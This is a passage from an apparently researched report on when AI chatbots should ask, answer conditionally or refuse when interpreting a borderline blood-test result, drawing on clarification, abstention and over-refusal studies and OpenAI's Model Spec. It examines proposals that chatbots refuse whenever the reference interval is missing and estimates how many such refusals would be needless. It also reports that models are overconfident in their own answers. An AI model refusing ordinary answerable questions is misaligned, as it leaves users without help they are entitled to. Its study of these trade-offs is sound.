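Answering without asking also leaves some of the work to the user, which might be an advantage. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that people who had answered an assistant's clarifying questions spent less time checking its final answer and accepted more errors.

### Giving a range, and three spreads it can confuse

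The third option is to say how far laboratories' limits differ:

> "Laboratories commonly set the upper limit for TSH between 4.2 and 5.3 mIU/L, so some would call your 4.5 slightly high and others would call it normal. Either way, it is close to the limit."

This suits a user who has no report to check. It shows that the result is near the edge of normal wherever the test was done, which is often what the user wants to know. But it doesn't say whether the user's own laboratory would flag the result, and a careless version can mislead because "the range" could refer to any of three spreads:

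| Spread | Example for TSH | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between healthy people | On Abbott's assay, 95% of healthy people have a TSH of 0.35–4.94 | Facts about the person, such as age, though never to a single value |
| Differences between laboratories' limits | The upper limit is 4.20 at one laboratory and 5.33 at another | The interval on the user's report |
| The model's own uncertainty | The model recalls Roche's upper limit as 4.2 but might be wrong | Looking the limit up |

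If a model answers "Normal TSH is about 0.4 to 5, but this is approximate", the user can't tell whether "approximate" means that people differ, that laboratories differ or that the model isn't sure. Each calls for a different next step, so the model should say which it means, with wording such as "healthy people range from", "laboratories set the limit between" or "I'm not certain of this figure".

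A model's uncertainty is the hardest of these to report accurately. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in an answer presented as their own with their confidence in the same answer presented as the user's. Every model was significantly more confident in its own answers, and that extra confidence didn't make its estimates more accurate. The gap was largest, at 26.8% on average, when models expressed their confidence in words. A response such as "I'm fairly sure the limit is 4.2" is therefore only weak evidence that the limit is 4.2.

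*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, which is a reason to keep conditional answers short. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

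### What ranges do to trust

A developer might worry that giving a range makes an assistant look unreliable. The best evidence on this comes from news about public statistics. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text containing an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain (1,484,000). Some saw only the estimate. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows their average ratings of uncertainty and trust, with higher numbers meaning more of each.

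| What people read | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the figure seem less certain but didn't significantly reduce trust. The vague sentence lowered trust in the figure by one point. Users should therefore trust a model more if it says "the upper limit is between 4.2 and 5.3" than if it says "the upper limit can vary somewhat", and the range also gives them more information.

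In a second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and people thought the estimate was about equally uncertain each time. Readers may notice that a range is there without taking in how wide it is. They could then treat an upper limit of "4.2 to 5.3" much like one of "2.1 to 7.0", although only the narrower range supports the conclusion that 4.5 is close to the limit. A reply that gives the narrower range should therefore also say that 4.5 is close to the limit. The effect of width isn't settled, however. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* mentions earlier research in which people may have trusted very wide ranges less.

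Readers also disagree about what a range signals, and averages hide this. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the field, 25–49% of participants in one group of studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as the opposite. In small focus groups about breast screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust.

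Each of those ranges surrounded an estimate of one true figure. The range of upper limits for TSH is different because each laboratory has a definite limit, which the user can find. Someone used to margins of error might think "4.2 to 5.3" means that nobody really knows the limit, so the reply needs to say that the exact limit is on the user's own report.

### General and specific caveats

A model can use a specific caveat to tell the user which fact decides the answer and where to find it. For a TSH of 4.5, it could write, "Whether 4.5 is high depends on your laboratory's upper limit, which should be next to the result." This caveat belongs only in replies about results that some laboratories would call high and others normal, so the user also learns from it that 4.5 is such a result. The user can't learn this from a general caveat such as "Normal ranges vary, so please see your doctor",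 because it is true of nearly every blood test and a model could attach it to a TSH of 2.0, 4.5 or 12.

Specific caveats match the advice given to doctors. Abadie (2026) writes in *Laboratory Reference Ranges*, a page in the Merck Manuals, that doctors should judge any result by the range of the laboratory that ran the test, and that the laboratory usually provides this range with the result.

Models use some general caveats much more often than others. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 replies from 41 models to mental health questions. It found that 85% recommended seeing a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. One model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, included a disclaimer in 91% of its replies. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that the share of answers to medical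 questions with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. It recommends making disclaimers compulsory and adapting them to the case.

The models in *Curbside Chatbots* varied their referrals by reader, recommending a professional in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers but only 66% of replies to clinicians.

There is little good evidence on whether general disclaimers work. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short advisory texts, some with disclaimers such as "This is general information, not medical advice." Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, and the position of the disclaimer did not significantly affect how much people felt it had influenced them. Some participants saw a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence by making the AI seem aware of its limits.

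I would not rely much on these results. People who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the version rated highest, so many of them can't have understood the question as intended. Todkar also reports trust by subject and by whether the text used persuasive language, but doesn't compare trust with and without a disclaimer. The study is consistent with the idea that people ignore standard warnings, but it doesn't show that they do.

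None of these studies compared a general caveat with one that names the deciding fact. The main argument for specific caveats is what they let the user do, which depends on whether people can read a laboratory report. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of how patients use online results. In one experiment with 1,817 American adults, only 51% recognised that an HbA1c of 8.4% in a standard table was outside the reference range.

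A caveat that only tells people to check the printed range will therefore fail many of them. The model should spell out the comparison: "If the second number in the range is smaller than 4.5, your result is slightly high." "Within your laboratory's range" is also better than "normal", which, as Timbrell points out, patients may take to mean healthy, common, desirable or harmless.

### What people do after reading a borderline result

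Lustria and colleagues describe a study of more than 829,000 outpatient test results in which patients opened 69% before the ordering clinician did. About 17% of the results patients looked at led to a message to a clinician within 24 hours, and adding patient-friendly educational material didn't meaningfully reduce this. Patients in the reviewed studies often struggled to judge borderline values and decide whether they needed follow-up, and general explanations of a test apparently don't resolve that uncertainty.

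Showing people where doctors start to worry seems to work better. In *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, 1,618 American adults saw test results on a line. Some versions marked a point well beyond the standard range with the words "Many doctors are not concerned until here." For slightly abnormal liver enzyme and creatinine results, the mark made people feel less urgency, and far fewer wanted to go to hospital or contact their doctor urgently. It generally made no difference for platelet counts. It also didn't change how people reacted to seriously abnormal results, so it didn't seem to make them complacent.

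A chatbot could do the same for TSH in one sentence: "Doctors usually recommend treatment once TSH reaches 10, or earlier if you have symptoms." This would probably help someone with a result of 4.5 more than knowing whether the laboratory's limit is 4.2 or 4.9. The experiment used diagrams of hypothetical results and measured what people intended to do, so a sentence in a chat could have a smaller effect. The sentence would falsely reassure a pregnant user, since different limits may apply in pregnancy, so the reply should mention that exception.

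Patients seem to like this kind of help from AI. In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, 131 adults used an assistant to read their laboratory results in a test version of a portal, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. The survey measured usability and satisfaction but did not measure accuracy.

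## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

A clarifying question takes up the user's time, delays the answer and may not get a useful reply. It is worth asking if it improves the final answer enough to outweigh these drawbacks. In decision theory, that improvement is measured by the expected value of information, which is the expected loss from the best answer the model can give now minus the expected loss from the best answer it can give once it knows the missing fact.

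Let θ be the missing fact, *y* the user's answer to the question, *a* a reply, and *L*(*a*, θ) the loss from giving that reply when the fact is θ. Then:

Value of asking = minₐ E[*L*(*a*, θ)] − E_y[ minₐ E[*L*(*a*, θ) | *y*] ]

In the first term, the model commits to one reply without knowing the fact. In the second, it picks the best reply for each answer the user might give, and the formula averages the losses over those answers. The model should ask when the question's value is greater than its cost, *c*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the same rule in terms of gains. Their agent asks the question with the highest net value, meaning its value minus its cost, and stops when no question has a net value above zero.

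Dong and colleagues trace this idea to *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, and to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied similar reasoning to software that offers help, using a Microsoft scheduling system called LookOut as the example. As a university lecture by Mutlu explains, such a system compares its confidence about what the user wants with two thresholds. It acts above the higher one, asks between the two, and does nothing below the lower one. By 2001, Horvitz and Tim Paek were applying models of users' goals to clarification in spoken dialogue systems.

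*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) used the value of information to rank questions that readers might ask about a post. For each question, a neural network estimated how likely each answer was and how much more complete the post would be with that answer added. These estimates can identify the best question on a list, but whether it is worth asking also depends on how useful the post is without an answer and on the burden of asking.

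### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model assigns a 60% probability to the user's laboratory having an upper limit of 4.2 for TSH, and a 40% probability to a limit of 4.94. We score each answer by the harm it could do. Wrongly calling a result of 4.5 normal scores 5, since the user might skip a repeat test. Wrongly calling it high scores 2, mainly for worry. A conditional answer scores 0.5 with either limit, because the user has to find the report and might misread it.

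| Reply | Loss if the limit is 4.2 | Loss if the limit is 4.94 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" | 5 | 0 | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 |
| "High" | 0 | 2 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |
| Conditional answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the model has to guess, it should guess "high", which has an expected loss of 0.8. The conditional answer lowers the expected loss to 0.5. If the user could always supply the limit, asking would remove that loss, so the question would be worth 0.5.

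Some users can't supply it. Suppose that a user can do so with probability *q*, and that the model otherwise falls back on the conditional answer. The expected loss from asking is then *c* + (1 − *q*) × 0.5. This is lower than 0.5 only if:

*c* < 0.5*q*

The better the answer a model can give without asking, the less it gains from a clarifying question. If 60% of users can supply the limit (*q* = 0.6), a model that can give a good conditional answer should ask for it only if the question costs less than 0.30. For a model that could only guess, the threshold is 0.8*q*, or 0.48. A question that costs 0.4 is therefore worth asking only if the model would otherwise have to guess.

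If the model gives the conditional answer and then asks for the printed interval, the question takes the user little more time than reading a sentence.

Answering first works well in experiments too, at least when users can correct mistakes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that compares the value of asking with the value of answering and perhaps being corrected. In tests on the ambiguous questions in CondAmbigQA, REVOIR often calculated that asking first would add nothing when simulated users could correct a wrong answer. With a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once corrections were possible.

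But users can correct a mistake only if they notice it. The simulated users knew what they had meant, so they could spot a wrong answer, just as someone who asked about the baseball Giants would immediately notice an answer about football. Someone who reads "your TSH is slightly high" has no reason to object, even if it is wrong, so the first answer has to tell them what to check.

### Raising and lowering the stakes

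The conditional answer won in the example partly because mistakes did fairly little harm. Suppose that 0.2 of that answer's cost is the effort of finding the report, and 0.3 is the expected harm from misreading it. If the stakes rise tenfold, the effort stays the same but the expected harm rises to 3. The table assumes that a question costs 0.4 and that 60% of users can answer it. When a user can't, the model gives whichever of the other replies has the lower cost.

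| Cost of mistakes | Guess "high" | Conditional answer | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the original | **0.08** | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Original | 0.80 | **0.50** | 0.60 |
| Ten times the original | 8.00 | 3.20 | **1.68** |

With these numbers, guessing is best when a mistake does less than 0.4 times the harm originally assumed, and asking is best when it does more than about 1.6 times that harm. A model should therefore guess when asked for the boiling point of water, but ask about a D-dimer result of 400 µg/L if the unit type is unknown, because wrongly calling the result normal could mean missing a blood clot.

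Dong and colleagues tested this effect with a game of 20 Questions in which the model identified either an animal or a disease. A correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10, and each question carried the same penalty in both versions. In the medical version, their agent kept asking questions for several rounds after a rival method had stopped. The rival method stopped once its confidence passed a fixed threshold, regardless of how serious a mistake would be.

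High stakes can also make it riskier to delay an answer by asking a question first. Someone with chest pain and a D-dimer result needs urgent care, and a model should tell them so before it asks which units the result is in.

### Uncertainty is a poor guide to value

Several methods have a model ask questions until its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is low. Like Intent-Sim, they can waste questions on facts that wouldn't change the verdict. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that an answer has no positive information value if it changes neither the system's beliefs nor the value of its later actions.

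Even among facts that matter, the most uncertain one isn't always the most valuable to learn. If the probability of the 4.2 limit were 30% instead of 60%, the entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.88 bits, but the best guess would still be "high", and its expected loss would rise from 0.8 to 1.4. A model that could otherwise only guess would gain more from learning the fact, even though it was less uncertain about it.

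In tests with GPT-5.4-mini, two methods based on uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. More reasoning time didn't have the same effect as calculating the value of a question. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to compose its answer.

Models that don't make this calculation are only slightly better at finding facts that matter than facts that don't. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 43 planning tasks, such as arranging door-to-door rides. In one task, a person knows that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but the records mention neither. Only the first deadline changes the best plan, although both sound equally important. The researchers identified the facts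 that matter using software that solves the planning problem exactly, instead of relying on opinion.

The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of the similar-looking facts that didn't. Their first plans were unworkable in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they received every fact at the start. The models could usually make a workable plan when they had all the facts, but they didn't find out the ones they needed.

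### What asking gained in software and office tasks

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real reports of software problems to measure the benefit of asking clarifying questions. A model shortened each report, removing details such as error messages and code. Coding agents then tried to fix the problem in three conditions: with the full report, with only the short version, or with the short version and a simulated user who had the full report.

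Asking questions raised the share of problems solved by up to 74% compared with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their full-report scores this way. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 61%, so being better at programming didn't make it better at using the answers.

These gains came from runs in which the prompt required the agents to ask. When the agents could choose whether to ask, the results depended heavily on the prompt. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the shortened reports and asked unnecessary ones on 8% of the full reports. A prompt stressing that questions were critical lowered these rates to 18% and 3%. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked questions on 36% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the prompts.

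Asking more questions didn't reliably bring better results. When required to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, but they solved similar shares of the problems. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that a user might not know. A health assistant would make the same mistake if it asked who manufactured the assay when it could ask for the reference interval printed on the lab report.

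In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) studied longer tasks, where each question interrupts someone's work. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing tests and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, asking added 21 to 32 percentage points to the share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions.

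Those gains are probably larger than for ordinary requests. Half of the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks were chosen because agents had consistently failed them without the missing information. On a set of programming tasks with fewer such cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 gained 22 points.

Pu and colleagues also varied the apparent cost of a question by changing how the prompt described the user. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas. The score is the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passed. Without asking questions, the agent scored 39.3%.

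| Description of the user in the prompt | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy with other tasks, but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Present and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The model gained 6.6 points from the 62 extra questions it asked between the first and second rows, but only 2.3 from the next 80, between the second and last rows. It seems to have asked its most useful questions first, although differences this small could be partly due to chance. Whether the last 80 were worth asking depends on the value of the user's time, which Pu and colleagues leave for future work.

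### Searching instead of asking

An agent with a search tool can try to fill a gap by searching instead of asking the user. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoBench to test when such an agent should stop searching and ask. The test has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that each take several searches to answer. At one to three points along the way, the description in the question fits more than one thing or contains an error, and the agent can ask a simulated user for a clue.

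The researchers compared what agents did at 146 of these points. The table gives the average for nine models.

| What the agent did | Got past the point correctly |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed with little searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

Repeated searching did worse than a quick guess for eight of the nine models. Agents may search more when a point is harder, so this doesn't prove that searching did harm, but searching clearly didn't replace asking. As Tao and colleagues point out, an agent that keeps searching has often already found several candidates, and more searching can't reveal which one the user meant. Asking scored high partly because the researchers chose points that a single clue could resolve.

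A search for the normal range of TSH has the same limitation, because it can't find the interval on this user's report. Searching worked better for the coding agents because the code often contained the missing detail. A model should therefore search for facts that are in sources it can access, and ask for those that only the user has.

Reminding the agents that questions might be ambiguous raised average accuracy on whole questions from 28.6% to 33.7% across ten models. With the reminder, Claude Opus 4.7 asked 1.05 clarifying questions per task, up from 0.58, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%.

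In all these coding and search tests, an agent that didn't ask had to commit to a single result instead of giving a conditional answer, so the tests compare asking with guessing. A chatbot that can give a good conditional answer to the TSH question would probably gain less from asking.

### Making each question count

A model can also make asking more worthwhile by learning more from each question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, from October 2026, trained a small Qwen model to do this for image requests. The researchers hid one to 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions. The model could question a simulated user before writing its own description, and its reward was the share of hidden details that the description included.

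After training, the model recovered 78.2% of the hidden details when it could ask one question per detail, up from 27.7% before. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. Trained versions that could choose how many questions to ask usually asked too few, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

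The researchers then tested the model with 76 people. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many questions as they wanted, up to 15. The table compares averages per image.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time taken | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
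| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model's images improved more, though both gains are small on a scale where identical images score 1. It took fewer questions and less time but more words, so counting only questions would overstate the saving. People may have stopped earlier because they had already conveyed what mattered, as the researchers suggest, or because they tired of the longer questions.

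Everyone in the study could look at the photograph while answering, so the missing fact was nearly always available to them. But many people asking about a TSH result don't have the laboratory report with them.

### Unreliable inputs and missing replies

The model has to estimate the probabilities in this calculation. In the TSH example, guessing "high" becomes better than the conditional answer once the chance of a 4.2 limit exceeds 75%. A model that puts the chance at 80% when it is really 60% would therefore guess when it should give the conditional answer, and models tend to be overconfident in their own answers.

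Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. Their method usually matched or beat methods with hand-tuned settings, but it could ask too many questions when the penalty for each was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the highest penalty per question, it scored −0.96, while asking no questions would have scored zero.

A model can avoid probabilities by comparing the worst case for each reply, as Tang and colleagues do when they measure how much a fact matters. In the TSH example, the worst-case loss is 5 for "normal", 2 for "high" and 0.5 for the conditional answer, so the conditional answer is the safest choice however common each limit is. Someone must still decide how bad each mistake would be, and a pregnant user might reasonably consider a wrong "normal" much worse than these numbers assume.

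REVOIR and Dong and colleagues' method both look only one question ahead, so they can also undervalue a question that becomes useful only after another one is answered. In one of the planning tasks, a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference by itself but changed the best plan once the other hidden facts were known. Similarly, whether a user with a TSH of 4.5 is pregnant may matter only if the printed upper limit is above 4.5.

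The rule *c* < 0.5*q* probably overstates the benefit of asking in the TSH example. It assumes that the conditional answer works equally well for everyone, but people who can't find their laboratory's limit can't use that answer or reply to the clarifying question. Suppose the loss from giving the conditional answer is 0.3 for the 60% who can find the limit and 0.8 for the 40% who can't. The average loss is still 0.5, but asking helps only the first group, and by at most 0.3 each. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if *c* is below 0.18, not 0.30.

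Real users are also less forthcoming than most simulated ones. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people worked with a planning agent. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also warn that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. Both points suggest using a lower value of *q* than tests with simulated users imply.

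Some products can't receive a reply, such as a tool that adds a written explanation to each result in a patient portal. For these products *q* is zero, so a question has no value however high the stakes are. The tool has to state the condition in its explanation, and it can often do better by using the laboratory's reference interval, which the portal may already hold.

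## Whether to refuse, and what developers' rules say

A model that doesn't know the laboratory's limit could decline to interpret a TSH of 4.5. Meyer and colleagues recommend, in the abstract of their paper on reference intervals, that AI chatbots be trained to refuse to interpret laboratory results when the user hasn't given the reference interval. They also recommend limiting the chatbots to professional use for now.

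### The case for refusal

They note that patients often ask about a result without giving the interval, so the model has to supply one. Its upper limits had a median CV of 15.8%, which is more error than laboratories usually allow in their own measurements. A patient can't tell that the interval is wrong, whereas a trained professional can write a better prompt and judge the reply. The restriction would last until better prompts, harmonised tests, improved models and regulation had reduced the problem.

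The comparison with laboratory error is fair. A result counts as high when it exceeds the upper limit, so a limit that is too low has much the same effect as a measurement that is too high by a similar percentage.

The restriction to professionals has less support. A program sent the study's prompts and collected the replies, so the experiment can't show whether a professional would notice a wrong interval. A doctor who has the laboratory report also doesn't need the model's interval.

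In their conclusion, Meyer and colleagues instead recommend that chatbots open to the public detect a missing interval and ask the user to supply it. This assumes that patients will keep using chatbots, and it replaces the refusal with a clarifying question.

### Results near the limit and far from it

An unstable limit makes a verdict unreliable only when the test result is close to that limit. Suppose again that a model's upper limits for TSH follow a bell curve centred on 4.2. The table shows how often the model would call various results high at the study's median CV and at the upper quartile, which a quarter of the CVs exceeded.

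| TSH (mIU/L) | Called high at a CV of 15.8% | Called high at a CV of 45.3% | Under the four manufacturers' intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | under 0.1% | 12% | Normal under all |
| 3.0 | 4% | 26% | Normal under all |
| 4.5 | 67% | 56% | High under one |
| 6.0 | over 99% | 83% | High under all |
| 12 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | High under all |

At the median CV, the model would almost always label TSH values of 2.0, 6.0 and 12 correctly. At the higher CV, it would alarm one in eight people with a value of 2.0, so the worry is serious for the tests on which models are least consistent.

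A model that refused whenever the interval was missing would refuse in all five cases. Under the log-normal curve used earlier, the four manufacturers' intervals disagree about only 11% of healthy people's results, so refusals for the other 89% would be needless. The share of needless refusals would probably be lower in practice, because people with borderline results have more reason to ask.

The rule would also block answers to questions that don't need an interval. For example, a model can tell someone that an HbA1c of 7.2% is in the diabetic range, because that depends on a shared decision limit.

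A D-dimer of 400 µg/L with no unit type is a much better case for refusal. The model can't safely judge the result against any limit it recalls, so it should decline to call it normal or high. It can still explain why and ask for the cut-off on the report.

Even a stable limit could be the wrong one for the user's laboratory. A conditional answer avoids both problems because it doesn't rely on a recalled limit.

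### Where refused users would go

Refusal protects people only if they then find a better answer. Meyer and colleagues didn't study what people do after a refusal, and there seems to be little direct evidence from anyone else. A refused user might wait for the doctor, search the web, post on a forum or try another chatbot. The doctor is a better source than a model that guesses, and physicians also did better than chatbots on the forum questions in Meyer's earlier study. A web search is likely to turn up a general range, which has the same defect as the model's answer.

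The invented scores from the TSH example show how much the destination matters. There, guessing "high" had an expected loss of 0.8 and the conditional answer 0.5. Suppose that a share *r* of refused users reach a doctor, who gives the right answer at a cost of 0.2 for the wait, and that the rest find another source that guesses. The expected loss from refusing is then:

0.2*r* + 0.8(1 − *r*) = 0.8 − 0.6*r*

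Refusing is better than guessing if any users reach a doctor, but better than the conditional answer only if more than half do. If mistakes did ten times as much harm, that threshold would rise to about 62%, because users who ended up with another guess would suffer more too. The calculation favors refusal by assuming that nobody who gets a conditional answer then sees a doctor.

Doctors' time is also limited. Meyer and colleagues warn that chatbots could burden the health system by making results seem more serious than they are. Turning away everyone who leaves out the interval could add to that burden.

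### Asking for the interval

A model has to notice that the interval is missing before it can either refuse at the right moment or ask for the interval, so refusing is no easier to build than asking. Both stop the model from relying on its own interval. But a user who has the report can get an answer one turn after a question, whereas a refusal gives them nothing.

Once the user supplies the interval, the model only has to compare the result with it. Newer models did this almost without error in the blood count study.

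The two approaches differ again when the user has only the number. The rule in the abstract would require the model to refuse, while the rule in the conclusion would require it to ask. The second rule doesn't cover what the model should do if the user replies that they don't have the report. In that case, the model could give a conditional answer.

A fixed rule has the advantage of being easy for a hospital to test. Checking that a chatbot never interprets a result without an interval is much easier than checking that it handles every borderline zone sensibly. But "always ask for the interval first" is just as easy to test, and Meyer and colleagues suggest that developers could add such a rule on top of a model's training.

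### Evidence on abstention and over-refusal

Researchers call it abstention when a model declines a question it can't answer reliably. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including underspecified questions, questions with false premises and questions that nobody can answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason made them worse, by 24% on average. A carefully written system prompt helped but didn't solve the problem. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that more capable models won't necessarily adopt Meyer's rule on their own, so a developer who wanted it would have to train or program it in.

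The Cologne experiment offers a little evidence that models abstain sensibly. For eight analytes, not including TSH, more than 2% of the replies broke the required format. The reasons given were mostly a lack of standardised intervals, missing clinical context or, for prostate-specific antigen, the test's irrelevance to women.

Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a model declines a question it could safely answer. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures it with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). This is not a close match for blood test questions, where a needless refusal would come from medical caution rather than an alarming word. A closer test would mix questions that need the lab's reference interval, such as one about a TSH of 4.5, with questions that don't, such as one about a TSH of 12, and count the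 refusals of each kind.

Developers treat needless refusals as a defect. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary "dead ends" and "caveats" after feedback from users. Two days later, the company described GPT-5.4 as delivering what people want "with less back and forth". The notes give no figures, so they don't show whether the removed caveats were useless. For the TSH question, a caveat about the printed limit is the most important part of the reply.

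### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is a public document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it a formal framework for model behaviour. The rules and examples below are from the version of 27 October 2025, which OpenAI replaced with a rewrite a year later. In that version, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its models in use did not yet fully follow it.

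Each instruction has a level of authority. The "root" rules, which nobody can override, rank highest, followed by instructions from OpenAI's system messages, from developers who build products on the models, and from users. "Guidelines" have the least authority, and a model may set one aside when the context suggests it should. The advice on clarifying questions is a guideline.

OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking. This is the same comparison as in the formula for the value of asking, but without numbers. A model should first look for the missing context in the conversation or in trusted sources, such as files and the web. If that doesn't work, it should usually "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and tell the user what information would improve the answer. The exceptions are when the task is too ambiguous or difficult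 to attempt, or when a wrong assumption would do too much harm. Where possible, the model should start on the task while asking its question.

Several examples show how OpenAI applied this:

| Request | What the model should do | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | List those in Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant a different Rochester | Asking which Rochester |
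| The Giants' roster, with no other context | Ask which team, or cover all of them | Giving the San Francisco baseball roster |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories | Writing a generic card |
| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medication | Guessing that it is ibuprofen, or replying "I can't answer that" |

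The first two rows probably differ because the user is much more likely to mean one Rochester than the other, while the Giants could be a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan. If the model remembers that the user supports the San Francisco team, it may give that roster without asking.

The pill bottle example is the most similar of these to the TSH question. In both, the missing fact is printed on something the user has, a mistake could do harm, and the model must not guess or refuse. But the model can say almost nothing useful about an unidentified pill, while it can give a good conditional answer about a TSH of 4.5.

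OpenAI also instructed its models never to refuse a request unless the chain of command, the ordering of those levels, requires it. That conflicts with Meyer's rule as a default for ChatGPT, but developers could still use the rule in other products. Their instructions outrank a guideline, so a hospital could tell its chatbot to decline any result that comes without an interval, and the model should comply.

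*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists a separate developer-level instruction to provide information without giving regulated advice. Comparing 4.5 with a printed limit seems to be information, while telling someone to change their levothyroxine dose would be much closer to regulated advice.

When a program rather than a person will read the output, OpenAI wants the model to use the exact format requested and ask no clarifying questions, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. The Cologne prompts asked for only two limits and a unit. By this standard, a model that returned a bare interval behaved correctly, and the one that declined to give limits for angiotensin-converting enzyme did not. Developers who want to know when a model lacks a fact therefore have to include a place to report that in the requested format, such as a field for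 the assumed laboratory limit.

### A ranking of outcomes

In its guidance on uncertainty, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

A refusal is in the middle, worse than any right answer and better than any wrong one. The ranking gives the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, so it can't settle whether a model should guess or refuse. Suppose that no answer scores 0, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −*w*. A guess that is right with probability *p* has a higher expected score than a refusal if:

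*p* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

If the user's laboratory is equally likely to use any of the four manufacturers' intervals, "normal" is right with probability 0.75. Guessing is then better than refusing only if *w*, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, is less than 3. The ranking is consistent with either choice, since someone who worries about missed thyroid disease might well set *w* at 5 and prefer refusing, while someone who expects a wrong answer to do little harm might set it at 1 and prefer guessing.

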